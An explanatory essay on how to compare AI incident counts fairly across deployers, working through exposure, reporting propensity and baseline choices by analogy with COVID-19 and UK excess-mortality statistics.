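# Comparing AI Incident Counts Across Deployers of Different Size: Exposure, Baselines and the Trouble with Z-Scores

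## Counts, exposure, rates and baselines

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or comes close to doing so, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist or a chatbot encouraging a user who is thinking about suicide. Regulators, researchers and journalists collect reports of these events, and an incident count is the number they collect over a month or a year. It is hard to compare counts fairly between deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users. A deployer with many users will have many incidents even if its system is safe, just as a large country has many deaths in an ordinary week. Epidemiologists met the same problem when they compared countries' excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what would be expected in normal times, so they had to decide how many deaths to expect and how to express the excess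 so that it did not simply follow population size. Some, but not all, of their methods carry over to AI incidents.

Incident counts alone can't show which of two deployers has the more dangerous system, because they also depend on how much each system is used and what share of harmful conversations is recorded. Suppose two hypothetical chatbot deployers, A and B, record 500 and 10 incidents in the same month. A's count is fifty times higher, but its users held 100 million conversations that month, while B's held 1 million. A therefore recorded 5 incidents per million conversations and B recorded 10. Suppose also that B's staff read a sample of transcripts every day, so that one in five harmful conversations is recorded, while at A only one in twenty is. A's 500 records then represent 10,000 harmful conversations, or 100 per million, and B's 10 records represent 50 harmful conversations, or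 50 per million. After both adjustments, A's rate of harmful conversations is twice B's.

### Three factors in one count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, name the three things that a raw incident count mixes together. As a product, they are:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

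Exposure is "the opportunity for harm to occur", measured in whatever unit suits the system, such as miles driven, conversations or test runs. Harm per unit of exposure is what most people mean when they ask how dangerous a system is. Reporting propensity is the chance that somebody notices, reports and records an event. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, list the same three factors and conclude that incident databases cannot measure risk without further data on how widespread the systems are and how often people report incidents.

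A small example shows how little a change in the count reveals. A chatbot starts with a million conversations a month, one harmful conversation in every 10,000, and a 20% chance that a harmful conversation gets onto the record. That gives 100 harmful conversations and 20 recorded incidents. The count can reach 40 in several ways:

| What changes | Conversations | Harmful per 10,000 | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
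|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 1 | 20% | 20 |
| Use doubles | 2,000,000 | 1 | 20% | 40 |
| The system becomes twice as harmful | 1,000,000 | 2 | 20% | 40 |
| Reporting doubles | 1,000,000 | 1 | 40% | 40 |
| Use triples and the system improves by a third | 3,000,000 | 0.67 | 20% | 40 |

In the last row the count doubles while each conversation becomes safer. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that these explanations call for very different policies, and that nobody can tell them apart without the denominator, his word for exposure. Real counts have more than doubled too. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a rise from 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025, and takes rising curves as a sign that deployment is outrunning safety work. Deployment may well be outrunning safety work, but any of the changes in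 the table could contribute to such a rise.

Reporting propensity is the factor people most easily forget. Carmakers in the United States must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a maker whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, simply because it hears about more of them.

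The propensity also differs between kinds of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that public repositories favour sudden and alarming events, while a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces anything that a newspaper would report or a court would hear. The identity is therefore safest when applied to one kind of event at a time. Repositories may also hold several records of related events. If three records describe one event, its "propensity" is three, so it is no longer a probability.

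Exposure needs a unit, and the choice of unit can greatly change the rate. Santoro gives the example of AI in a hospital, where one could count every model output, every clinical decision in which a doctor responded to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system was active. Suppose that 12 patients came to harm, against 600,000 outputs, 20,000 decisions and 4,000 encounters. The hospital then has 0.02, 0.6 or 3 harms per thousand, depending on the unit. A different unit can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two chatbots each have a million conversations, the first with 10 incidents and 50 messages per conversation, and the second with 5 incidents and 5 messages per conversation. The first has twice as many incidents per conversation, but the second has five times as many per message. The right unit depends on how the harm comes about, and in particular on whether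 the risk builds up with every message.

### Baseline, excess and two scores

Dividing recorded incidents by exposure gives a rate equal to harm per unit of exposure multiplied by reporting propensity. Two deployers' rates are therefore comparable only if both record roughly the same share of the harm that occurs.

An analyst who does not know what share of harmful events is recorded can still compare a deployer with its own past. If one harmful event in twenty was recorded last year and one in twenty is recorded this year, the share cancels out in the comparison. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute levels, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. The comparison would no longer work if, say, the deployer added a "report this answer" button halfway through the year.

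A comparison with the past needs a baseline, which is the number of events to expect if nothing unusual had happened. Nobody can observe that number, so it has to be estimated. For deaths, the Health Foundation, a British charity, explains that the estimate is either the average of earlier years or a model that allows for population structure and long-term changes in mortality. The average is simple, but it works badly when mortality is already rising or falling. This problem is severe for AI systems with fast-growing use. If a chatbot's use and its incidents both grow by 5% a month, with no change in the system or in reporting, each month's count will be about 35% above the average of the previous twelve months, and using that average as a baseline would make every month look unusually high.

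Once there is a baseline, there are several ways to express a departure from it. Suppose a deployer expects 100 incidents in a month. In normal times its monthly count varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 (the standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average). This month it records 120 incidents over 10 million conversations. Then:

- the rate is 120 ÷ 10 million, or 12 incidents per million conversations;
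- the baseline is 100;
- the excess is 120 − 100 = 20 incidents;
- the P-score is 20 ÷ 100 = 20%;
- the Z-score is 20 ÷ 10 = 2.

The P-score is the excess as a percentage of the baseline. The statistics website Our World in Data (2025) uses it for mortality, as the percentage difference between a country's reported deaths and the deaths projected from earlier years. The Z-score instead divides the excess by the standard deviation. According to Our World in Data's guide to excess mortality, the European monitoring network EuroMOMO compiles Z-scores.

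The excess measures the problem in number of incidents, so it is usually larger for a larger deployer. The P-score adjusts for size by expressing the excess as a percentage of the baseline, so 20 extra incidents on a baseline of 100 and 20,000 extra on a baseline of 100,000 both give 20%. The Z-score measures how far the count lies outside its usual fluctuation, and for the same percentage rise it tends to be higher in a larger population.

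### How much variation is normal

The standard deviation of 10 in this example comes from the Poisson model, the usual starting point for counts of rare events, with an average of 100. The model assumes that there are very many occasions on which an event could happen, that the chance on each occasion is small, and that events are independent. Under these assumptions, the variance of the count (the square of its standard deviation) equals its mean, as the lecture slides in Statpower's *Modeling Overdispersion* set out. A count that averages λ therefore has a standard deviation of √λ.

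A small deployer's monthly count is very noisy relative to its average. The standard deviation is 2 for an average of 4 incidents a month (half the average), 10 for an average of 100 (a tenth), and 100 for an average of 10,000 (one per cent). A deployer that averages 4 will record 8 or more about one month in twenty by chance alone, and a journalist could then truthfully report that incidents had doubled. Under the same model, a deployer that averages 100 will record 120 or more in about three months out of a hundred.

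Real counts often vary more than this. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion, which Lancaster University's *Methods for Spatially Aggregated Data* defines as random variation greater than the Poisson model predicts. Its causes, according to the documentation of the statistics package SAS, include variables missing from the model, sources of random variation that the model ignores, and correlation between observations. For example, students may use a chatbot differently in exam season, and an analyst who leaves out the calendar will see unexplained swings. A trick for getting round a safety filter may also spread on social media, so that one incident leads to others.

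Some overdispersion comes from causes that act on all users at once, and this variation does not average out as a deployer grows. Suppose frequent updates to a model move its harm rate for all users up and down by about 10% from month to month. A deployer with an average of 100 incidents has a Poisson variance of 100, and the shared swings add (10% of 100)² = 100, so the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 14. For a deployer with an average of 10,000 incidents, the Poisson variance is 10,000 and the shared swings add 1,000² = 1,000,000, so the standard deviation is about 1,005, roughly ten times the 100 that the Poisson model gives. All users of a chatbot may depend on the same model and filter, so shared swings probably matter a good deal for AI incidents.

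Ignoring overdispersion produces false alarms. If the monthly count for the deployer with 120 incidents against an expected 100 really has a standard deviation of 30 rather than 10, its Z-score falls from 2 to 0.67, and the month was ordinary. An analyst can enlarge the standard deviation to match the past data, but *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* recommends this only as a last resort, after looking for the missing explanatory factor, because large unexplained variation is a sign that the analyst does not yet understand the process.

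### Detection and comparison

People use incident counts to detect whether something unusual is happening at a particular deployer, and to compare which deployer is doing worse and by how much. It helps to keep these uses separate. The Z-score suits detection because it measures a change against the deployer's normal variation, but it is a poor guide to comparison.

The P-score is better for comparing changes, but comparing levels of danger requires rates. Suppose that one deployer's system harms 1,000 people per million conversations every month, while another's harms 10 in a normal month and 12 in this one. If use is constant and recording is perfect, the P-score is zero for the first deployer and 20% for the second, although the first deployer's system is more than eighty times as harmful. This limitation is acceptable in mortality studies, because their baseline consists largely of deaths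 that would have happened without the pandemic. But a deployer is partly responsible for its usual level of incidents, so subtracting that level also removes some of what a comparison is meant to find.

NHTSA designed its crash reporting to detect defects. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency calls the programme an "early-warning mechanism" and declines to add fleet mileage, saying this would change the focus of the reports and the burden on companies. It can ask for mileage later if it opens an investigation. This is reasonable for a regulator looking for defects, since a single strange crash can justify an investigation even when the mileage is unknown. But without mileage, the reports alone cannot be used to rank the companies, as NHTSA has said.

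The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects reports of harm from medical devices, is stricter still. Its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* rules out using the reports to compare devices or to judge whether a device's event rate has changed over time. Mengesha and colleagues would allow comparisons over time where the biases are stable, which an analyst has to check in each case.

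A fair comparison between deployers needs a common definition of the event. NHTSA's rules don't provide one for comparing self-driving vehicles with vehicles that only assist a driver. A crash after which the car needs towing is reportable for a self-driving vehicle, but for a driver-assistance vehicle it is reportable only if something more serious happened, such as an injury that needed hospital treatment. The comparison also needs a common unit of exposure, and the analyst has to state any baseline the measure depends on so that others can try a different one. Finally, the deployers must be similarly likely to notice and report what goes wrong. Car crashes come closer than most AI harms to meeting these conditions, because a mile is an obvious unit and companies know how far their vehicles drive, whereas most other AI systems have no public exposure figure.

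## Three countries in spring 2020: average or low-quantile baseline

Governments count deaths far more completely than anyone counts AI incidents. In Germany, Belgium, and England and Wales, almost every death is registered within a few weeks, and the statistical offices know the population size. The main difficulty in comparing the three is therefore the baseline. For spring 2020, a single decision about it could raise the estimate of Germany's excess deaths by half.

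*Excess deaths, baselines, Z-scores, P-scores and peaks* (Davies, 2020) compares England and Wales, Germany, and Belgium during the first wave of COVID-19. England and Wales customarily used the average of the previous five years as the baseline, Germany the average of four, and Belgium the average of eleven. These averages are calculated week by week, so the expected number of deaths for week 12 of 2020 is the mean of the deaths in week 12 of the earlier years.

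### How an old epidemic hides a new one

An average of past years includes deaths from those years' epidemics and heat waves. All three places had influenza epidemics of varying strength in their reference years, and Germany and Belgium also had deadly heat waves. Germany's influenza epidemic of early 2018 was especially severe. According to *Mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 27,000 people died in its worst week, compared with 20,000 in the same week of earlier years. In a four-year average, those 7,000 extra deaths add 1,750 to the number expected in that week of 2020. In general, S extra deaths in one of n reference years raise the baseline by S/n and lower the excess calculated for a later year by the same amount.

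For weeks 11 to 23 of 2020, from mid-March to early June, Davies finds 7,602 excess deaths in Germany relative to the four-year average, or 11,639 if 2018 is left out of the average. Including 2018 lowers the excess by 4,037 deaths. Because 2018 is only one of the four years, it must have had about 16,000 more deaths in those weeks than the other three years did on average. Compared with 2018 alone, spring 2020 had about 4,500 fewer deaths. (The text once gives the period as weeks 11 to 21, but 7,602 deaths among 83 million people is 92 per million, which matches the tabulated figure for weeks 11 to 23.)

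Germany had about 9,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths by then, more than its excess over the four-year average. This can happen when deaths from other causes fall. *Estimation of R0 for the spread of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* reports that influenza killed far fewer people in 2020 than in the preceding years, because 2017 and 2018 were exceptionally bad years for influenza. As a result, German deaths in weeks 10 to 14 were below the 2016–2019 average while the new virus was spreading.

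The timing of past epidemics matters as well as their size. German influenza epidemics tended to peak around week 9, shortly before COVID-19 arrived, while those in England and Wales peaked around week 2. Davies moved the 2020 deaths one week earlier or later against the same baseline and recalculated the excess:

| | One week earlier | Actual timing | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,760 | 7,602 | 12,094 |
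| England and Wales | 57,088 | about 58,600 | 63,088 |
| Belgium | 8,446 | about 8,900 | 9,289 |

The number of deaths is the same in every column. Moving the German deaths a week earlier only replaces the week 23 baseline with the week 10 baseline, which is 4,842 deaths higher. Some of that difference comes from the 2018 epidemic, and some is the usual decline in deaths between early March and June. The exercise overstates the problem somewhat, because if the virus had arrived a week earlier, the deaths it caused would have moved but ordinary deaths would have kept their usual seasonal timing.

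Germany's result varies so much because its excess was small. An error of 4,000 deaths in the baseline changes a total of 7,602 by about half, but a total of 58,600 by only 7%. Italian data show the same pattern. *A statistical model to identify excess mortality in Italy* (Bella, Bonifazi and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method with three common ones. For March to May 2020, when Italy's first wave was at its worst, the four estimates ranged from about 49,000 to 58,000 excess deaths. For the winter of 2016–17, they ranged from 23,000 to 48,000. The choice of baseline matters most when the excess is small, as it probably is in most months of an AI system's operation.

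### The low-quantile baseline

Davies proposes to define the baseline as the number of deaths when no influenza epidemic or heat wave is under way. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide each week's deaths by the population in millions.
2. For each past year, find the 10% quantile, the level that only 10% of weeks fell below. In a year of 52 weeks this is roughly the sixth-lowest week.
3. Take the median of these values across the years.
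4. Subtract that one number from every week of 2020 and add up the differences.

A severe epidemic hardly touches this baseline. It adds deaths to weeks that were already among the highest of the year, and the sixth-lowest week stays where it was. The quantiles for all ages, in weekly deaths per million, were:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 152 | 150 | 149 | 152 | 151 |
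| Germany | 189 | 191 | 193 | 195 | 192 |
| Belgium | 158 | 158 | 158 | 159 | 158 |

The severe year 2018 does not stand out in any row. Using a single year's quantile for Germany gives an excess for weeks 11 to 21 of between 330 and 396 per million, depending on the year, around a central figure of 363. A much longer daily series for England and Wales, from 1970 to 2014, gives about 153 deaths per million per week, close to the recent values.

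But the German numbers rise by two every year. If that trend continued, the right figure for 2020 would be 197, not 192. Over thirteen weeks, that difference of five deaths per million per week adds up to 65, or about a sixth of the German excess that the method reports for weeks 11 to 23. Neither a median of past quantiles nor a plain average of past years accounts for such a trend.

The method also doesn't adjust for age. Germany's quantile is about 27% higher than that of England and Wales, largely because Germany has a larger share of people over 65. Among people over 65, the gap is about 14%. Davies therefore calculates separate baselines for people over and under 65.

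The next table gives the excess per million, for all ages, under both baselines. COVID-19 had caused few deaths in any of the three places by the end of week 10.

| | Weeks 1–10, average | Weeks 1–10, low quantile | Weeks 11–23, average | Weeks 11–23, low quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | −428 | 402 | 993 | 1,161 |
| Germany | −132 | 398 | 92 | 378 |
| Belgium | −98 | 382 | 771 | 1,019 |

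In weeks 11 to 23, the three countries rank in the same order under both baselines, but the gaps between them differ greatly. The excess in England and Wales is almost eleven times Germany's over the average baseline and three times Germany's over the low-quantile baseline. Both ratios are calculated correctly, and a newspaper could have printed either.

The figure of −428 for England and Wales is probably a slip. It would mean about 25,000 fewer deaths than usual in ten weeks, and it doesn't match the figures for the two age groups. Those are 388 below average per million people over 65 and 9 below average per million younger people, or about 80 below average per million for the whole population. Some other entries have smaller mismatches, so minor differences in the table mean little.

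### Ordinary winters as excess

England and Wales had an unusually mild start to 2020, whether the true figure is 428 or 80 below average. Against the low baseline, this appears as an excess of 402 deaths per million. Evidence from the Netherlands also points to a mild winter in the region. *Excess Deaths during Influenza and Coronavirus Disease and Infection-Fatality Rate* (van Asten, Harmsen and colleagues, 2021) describes the country's 2020 influenza epidemic as short and mild, with about 400 excess deaths. *Dynamics of infection, vaccination and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Koster, Sluiskes and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer older Dutch people than expected died until mid-March.

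Over the low baseline, Germany had 40 excess deaths per million per week in weeks 1 to 10 but only 29 in weeks 11 to 23. This baseline therefore makes an ordinary winter with little influenza look worse than the first wave of the pandemic.

For Germany in weeks 11 to 23, the low baseline gives an excess of 378 deaths per million, while an average that leaves out 2018 gives 140. So about 240 of the 378 would have appeared in an average spring, even without the severe influenza of 2018. Davies subtracts the 108 confirmed COVID-19 deaths per million from the 378 and notes that how much of the remaining 270 belongs to the pandemic depends on how strong that winter's influenza was and how fast it faded. An analyst who wants to know the effect of the pandemic still has to estimate how many of those deaths were ordinary, which the average was supposed to do.

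The low baseline removes the German puzzle about timing, because it is one number for the whole year and moving the deaths a week earlier or later makes no difference. But it is stable only because it ignores the season. Deaths in January normally exceed deaths in July, so an analyst who expects the same number in both will find an excess every January.

### Baselines that keep the season

EuroMOMO, the European monitoring network, takes an approach between these two. Its *Methods* describes a model that uses up to five years of past data, but only from weeks 16 to 25 in spring and weeks 37 to 44 in autumn, when influenza and heat waves are least likely. The model also excludes 2020, 2021 and 2022. It fits a straight line to the remaining weeks to account for slow changes in the population, and adds a yearly sine curve where needed. The line and any curve together give the expected deaths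 for every week, including the winter and summer weeks left out of the fit. The older Serfling method, which *Influenza‐associated mortality determined from all‐cause mortality, Denmark 2010/11‐2016/17* describes as a common way to estimate winter excess, also builds a seasonal baseline from periods with little or no influenza.

This keeps most past epidemics out of the baseline while still allowing for seasonal variation. The curve is weakest in midwinter, because spring and autumn weeks lie between the yearly peak and trough and give only indirect evidence of how high it would be in a winter without epidemics. Bella and colleagues criticise quiet-period baselines for this reason. Van Asten and colleagues, who remove past events from a five-year baseline, concede that the true winter level "remains difficult to estimate".

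Bella and colleagues instead simultaneously fit a rising line, a yearly wave and a separate hump for each epidemic or heat wave to the whole series. The wave already allows for more deaths in winter, yet each cold season in Italy from 2010–11 to 2018–19 still had between about 16,000 and 47,000 deaths above it. This method therefore finds an excess every winter, as the low quantile does. Any baseline that excludes epidemics will do so in a country that has an epidemic nearly every year, though a seasonal curve at least keeps the part of the winter rise unrelated to epidemics out of the excess.

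Another approach, used in the US study *Direct and indirect mortality impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic*, is to estimate how deaths rise with the weekly level of influenza and remove those deaths from the baseline. The study does this because influenza varies so much from year to year that an average season is hard to define. Dutch figures show similar variation. Over ten seasons, epidemics averaged about 4,000 excess deaths each, but one season had nearly 600 fewer deaths than the baseline and the 2017–18 epidemic had 9,373 more.

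A simpler repair is to use the median over past years, which preserves the seasonal pattern and isn't distorted by a single extreme value. With three years at 20,000 deaths in a given week and one at 27,000, the mean is 21,750 and the median is 20,000. But if two of the four years were bad in the same week, the median would lie halfway between the good years and the bad ones. According to a paper from the German parliament (Bundestag, 2024), the Federal Statistical Office has compared deaths with four-year medians since June 2021.

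*An open-sourced, web-based application to analyze weekly excess mortality* (Németh, Jdanov and Shkolnikov, 2021) describes a tool that can set a separate low baseline for each week of the year by averaging only the lowest quarter of past values for that week. This avoids the absurd January excess. But with four or five reference years, the lowest quarter is only one or two values, so chance strongly affects the baseline and tends to lower it.

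### Usual deaths and avoidable deaths

Low baselines have so far been criticised here for counting ordinary winter deaths as excess. In *What should be the baseline when calculating excess mortality?*, Shkolnikov, Klimkin and colleagues (2022) do this on purpose, because they argue that an average makes winter deaths look inevitable when better public health could prevent some of them. One of their baselines uses the lowest weekly death rates of previous years, and another uses the 13 lowest weeks of the same year. They applied both to age-adjusted death rates in 35 industrialised countries. In years without an extraordinary epidemic, these baselines show a substantial excess, whereas conventional methods usually find one near or below zero. Added up over two or three years, this "usual" excess is comparable to the losses from COVID-19.

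Davie, Baker and colleagues (2007), in *Trends and determinants of excess winter mortality in New Zealand*, point out that the winter rise in deaths varies considerably from country to country, which suggests that some of it is avoidable. If the season alone caused the rise, we would expect countries with similar winters to have similar rises.

But a baseline of this kind is a target and would make a poor forecast. *Seasonal Mortality and its Impact on Spatial Inequality in Life Expectancy*, a study of Italian regions, takes the deaths in the three months with the fewest, multiplies them by four and calls the result "ideal" mortality. Nobody expects a whole year to go as well as its best three months. The quiet months also include preventable deaths. Hajat and Gasparrini (2016), in *The Excess Winter Deaths Measure*, found that more than 40% of the deaths attributable to cold in London fell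 outside December to March.

The baselines differ, then, in the question they answer:

| Baseline | Question | Effect of a past epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the same week in past years | How many more deaths than in an average recent year? | Raises the baseline |
| Median of the same week in past years | How many more than in a typical recent year? | Small if bad years are rare |
| Curve fitted to spring and autumn (EuroMOMO) | How many more than the season alone would bring? | Small |
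| Low quantile of all weeks (Davies) | How many more than in a quiet week? | Almost none |
| Lowest weeks of the same year (Shkolnikov and colleagues) | How many more than if every week had gone as well as the best ones? | None |

The average is easier to defend than Davies allows. It needs no model, anyone can check it with a spreadsheet, and it matches what most people mean by "usual" when they ask whether more people are dying than usual. Németh and colleagues note that the statistical office for England and Wales and several newspapers have relied on it. There is also a statistical argument for keeping 2018 in the German average. Severe influenza recurs, and nobody knows in advance which winters will be bad, so the best forecast includes some allowance for them. Dropping the bad years afterwards makes the forecast too low on average.

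By mid-March 2020, however, the German winter was nearly over and influenza had been mild. An analyst trying to isolate the effect of COVID-19 from then on already knew that 2018 would not be repeated, and had good reason to expect fewer deaths than the four-year average. Whether to include 2018 in the baseline therefore depends partly on what information the analyst may use to set it.

Norway recently had a similar dispute. White, Nygaard and colleagues (2025), in *Excess all-cause mortality in Norway in 2024*, projected mortality forward from 2010–2019 and found 2,898 excess deaths in 2024, or 7%. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health had included 2023, itself a year of high mortality, in its baseline. In *A debatable representation of all-cause mortality in Norway in 2024*, its researchers, Knudsen, Forthun and colleagues (2026), report 1,415 extra deaths, which is within the normal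 range of variation. They defend including 2023 and argue that the virus is now among the normal causes of death and that their job is to notice changes as they happen.

In a reply under the same title, White, Nygaard and colleagues (2026) accept that the institute's model suits real-time surveillance. They object that a press release compared results for 2022 and 2023, measured from a pre-pandemic baseline, with a result for 2024 measured from the new one, and announced that mortality was back to its earlier level. They are right on this narrower point, because some of the apparent recovery came from the change of baseline, and a reader of the press release could not have known how much.

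### Quiet weeks for an AI deployer

An average baseline can make a deployer's record look better because its past was worse. Suppose a trick for evading a chatbot's safety filter caused a burst of harmful conversations last spring. The burst raises the number of incidents an analyst expects this spring, so this spring's count looks better by comparison. A low quantile would keep a short burst from raising the baseline. It would also subtract less of the usual harm that the deployer is partly responsible for.

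It would treat small deployers unfairly, though. Take three deployers with a constant level of use and danger, whose weekly incidents vary only by chance, as in the Poisson model. The 10% quantile lies below the average simply because some weeks are luckier than others, and the gap is proportionally larger for small counts:

| Average incidents per week | 10% quantile | Average excess | P-score |
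|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 100 | 87 | 13 | 15% |
| 10,000 | about 9,872 | about 128 | 1.3% |

Nothing unusual happened at any of the three deployers, yet the smallest appears to have twice its expected number of incidents week after week. The effect is slight for countries. Even Belgium, the smallest of Davies's three, has about 1,800 deaths in a quiet week, so chance alone would put the quantile only about 3% below the average. An analyst could reduce the unfairness by counting a small deployer's incidents over months instead of weeks, but would then notice changes later. Growth in use causes a separate problem for low baselines.

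EuroMOMO's approach requires an agreed calendar of quiet periods, which AI deployers don't yet have. Epidemiologists chose spring and autumn because decades of data show when influenza and heat waves occur. Chatbot incidents may also be seasonal, but a new model or a newly discovered trick can appear in any week. A deployer that picks its quiet weeks after seeing the counts can make the excess larger or smaller. Deployers would have to publish their choice beforehand, along with the dates of model updates and reporting changes, so that outsiders could check whether the chosen weeks were comparable.

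## The United Kingdom in 2023: which past years set the expectation

Official estimates of excess deaths in the United Kingdom in 2023 range from about 18,000 fewer deaths than expected to 31,000 more. They all use the same number of actual deaths, but differ in which past years set the baseline and whether the baseline follows a trend. In 2020 such choices changed the size of a large excess, but by 2023 deaths were close enough to the expected number that these choices determined whether there was an excess at all.

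### From an average to a regression

Until February 2024, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) used the average number of deaths registered in five earlier years as its baseline. For 2019, it averaged 2014 to 2018. The five-year period normally moves forward by one year each January, but the pandemic interrupted this. For 2021, the ONS used 2015 to 2019, and for 2022 it used 2016 to 2019 and 2021, leaving out 2020.

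An average of past counts ignores changes in the population. Between 2006 and 2023 the UK grew from 60.8 to 68.3 million people, and the number aged 70 or over rose by 35%, so deaths would have risen even if the risk of dying at each age had stayed the same. Meanwhile, that risk was falling. The age-standardised death rate, the rate the country would have with a fixed mix of ages, declined until 2011, stayed roughly level until 2018 and then fell 3.9% in 2019.

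The new method is a regression that allows for both changes. The ONS sorts deaths by age group, sex and place, and models the count in each group. Leaving out some details, the monthly version is:

log(expected deaths) = log(population) + effects of age and sex + effect of the month + trend × time

The term log(population), called an offset, accounts for exposure in a model of counts. A regression normally estimates each variable's coefficient from the data, but an offset's coefficient is fixed at 1, so a group with twice the population has twice the expected deaths, other things being equal. Subtracting log(population) from both sides leaves log(expected deaths ÷ population) on the left, so the model describes a death rate. It is still fitted to counts, and it can allow for the greater relative noise in small groups. The office uses a quasi-Poisson model, which estimates from the data how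 far the variance exceeds the Poisson value.

An analyst of AI incidents could use the number of conversations as the offset. Suppose a chatbot has 5 recorded incidents per million conversations and its use grows from 10 million to 15 million conversations a month. The expected number of incidents rises from 50 to 75, so a month with 75 incidents has no excess, though it would have an excess of 25 against the old average of 50. The offset's fixed coefficient assumes that incidents rise in proportion to conversations. That would be wrong if the new users were, say, younger and more easily harmed than the old ones. The model would then need separate groups of users, as the mortality model has separate age groups.

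The analyst also needs the exposure figure in time, which even a national statistical office doesn't have. The mid-2022 population estimates for England and Wales came out in November 2023, so the ONS uses projections in the meantime and revises its estimates of excess deaths later.

For each month, the model uses five years of data that end a year earlier. The baseline for January 2024, for example, comes from February 2018 to January 2023. The one-year gap prevents a new epidemic from raising the expected number of deaths before anyone has decided how to handle it in the data. The statisticians also remove the months in which COVID-19 was the underlying cause of at least 15% of UK deaths (April and May 2020, and November 2020 to February 2021).

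The two methods give these annual excess deaths for the UK:

| | Five-year average | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 25,224 | 522 |
| 2019 | 6,006 | −34,408 |
| 2020 | 84,064 | 76,412 |
| 2021 | 61,907 | 55,079 |
| 2022 | 38,960 | 43,456 |
| 2023 | 31,442 | 10,994 |

The regression is more believable for 2019. The age-standardised death rate fell that year by the most since 2009, yet the average shows an excess of 6,006 deaths because the population was larger and older than in 2014–2018. For 2023, the regression gives about a third of the excess that the average gives. Population growth and ageing explain part of the difference. According to the ONS, another notable part arises because the regression excludes individual pandemic months, whereas the average excluded the whole of 2020.

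Neither column corrects for the timing of death registrations. British figures count deaths by the date of registration, and registration offices close on public holidays. In 2011, registrations dipped in the two weeks around Easter and jumped in the next two as the offices caught up. In a discussion paper on possible refinements, ONS (2024) tested a correction for Easter, which moves between March and April, and the 2018 estimate changed from 522 excess deaths to 3,904 fewer deaths than expected. The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities accounts for working days by using person-working-days instead of population as the offset. AI incident counts could have a similar problem if a deployer's review team works through a backlog after a holiday.

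### Five baselines for one year

Nothing in the data dictates a window of five years. The ONS chose it to match the old average and calls the number "essentially arbitrary". Its discussion paper repeats the calculation with windows of three to seven years:

| Length of baseline | Excess in 2019 | Excess in 2020 | Excess in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | −36,709 | 89,945 | −17,932 |
| 4 years | −24,176 | 74,676 | −11,386 |
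| 5 years | −34,408 | 76,412 | 10,994 |
| 6 years | −26,065 | 63,884 | 15,417 |
| 7 years | −26,522 | 67,364 | 14,880 |

With all five windows, deaths were below the expected number in 2019 and far above it in 2020. For 2023, some windows put deaths above the expected number and others below it, probably because of where 2019 falls in the window. Death rates were unusually low in 2019 and higher from 2020 to 2022, even with the peak months excluded. A three-year window for 2023 includes little data from before 2019, so its trend line rises steeply and gives a high expected number. A longer window also includes the higher rates before 2019, which flatten the line.

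The published 95% confidence interval for 2023 runs from 8,719 to 13,269, and all four alternative estimates lie outside it. The interval covers only the error in estimating the model's coefficients from the chosen five years of data. It leaves out the random variation in deaths and the effect of choosing a different window.

The ONS warns against picking the window that gives the most plausible answer, since that would mean using the model's outputs to choose its inputs. A longer window would also have made the expected deaths for 2024 look more reasonable, but the ONS thought this might only keep the swing between 2019 and the pandemic years in the data for longer.

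### Projecting a trend or carrying forward a level

The regression extends its trend line a year beyond the data. An alternative is to use the trend line's level at the end of the data as the baseline, adjusted for population and season. This tests whether mortality is higher than it was a year earlier, rather than whether more people died than if the recent trend had continued.

The ONS sees three problems with projecting a trend. The trend can change direction, and its direction is especially hard to judge just after a pandemic. A winter of high mortality near the end of the window also tilts the trend line upwards, even though low mortality often follows, because some of the people who died would otherwise have died soon afterwards. Finally, if health worsens gradually, the projection includes the worsening, and high mortality in one period is "baked into the expectation for the next period".

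A chatbot whose harm rate rises by 5% a year shows how far this can go. Suppose it has 100 incidents per million conversations in the first year, and therefore 127.6 in the sixth:

| Baseline for the sixth year | Expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of years 1 to 5, projected | 127.6 | 0 |
| Level of year 5, carried forward | 121.6 | 6.1 |
| Average of years 1 to 5 | 110.5 | 17.1 |
| Level of year 1, kept fixed | 100 | 27.6 |

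A projected trend keeps the excess at zero however long the deterioration lasts. Carrying the last level forward shows an excess of 5% every year, but never the accumulated rise. Despite its faults, the plain rolling average shows more of that rise because it lags behind, but only the fixed baseline shows all of it.

For the UK in 2023, projecting the fitted trend gives 10,994 excess deaths and carrying the level forward gives 9,762, so the choice matters little. In 2012 the choice changes the sign, from 10,020 with projection to −3,549 with the level carried forward. Carrying the level forward gives the lower figure in every year from 2011 to 2023 except 2019, because the fitted trend usually pointed downwards.

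By 2024 the baseline's trend pointed steeply upwards, because the five-year window for September 2024 began around October 2018, which put the low mortality of 2019 near its start and the worse years after it. The model's expected number of deaths in England and Wales for the first 38 weeks of 2024 was 444,865, slightly more than the 444,099 registered in the same weeks of 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19. The resulting excess was −32,114, lower than for the same weeks of any year since 2011. The ONS found this broadly credible, since the age-standardised death rate was about as low as in 2019, when the excess was similar. Still, a baseline as high as the 2020 death toll would make a moderately bad year hard to notice.

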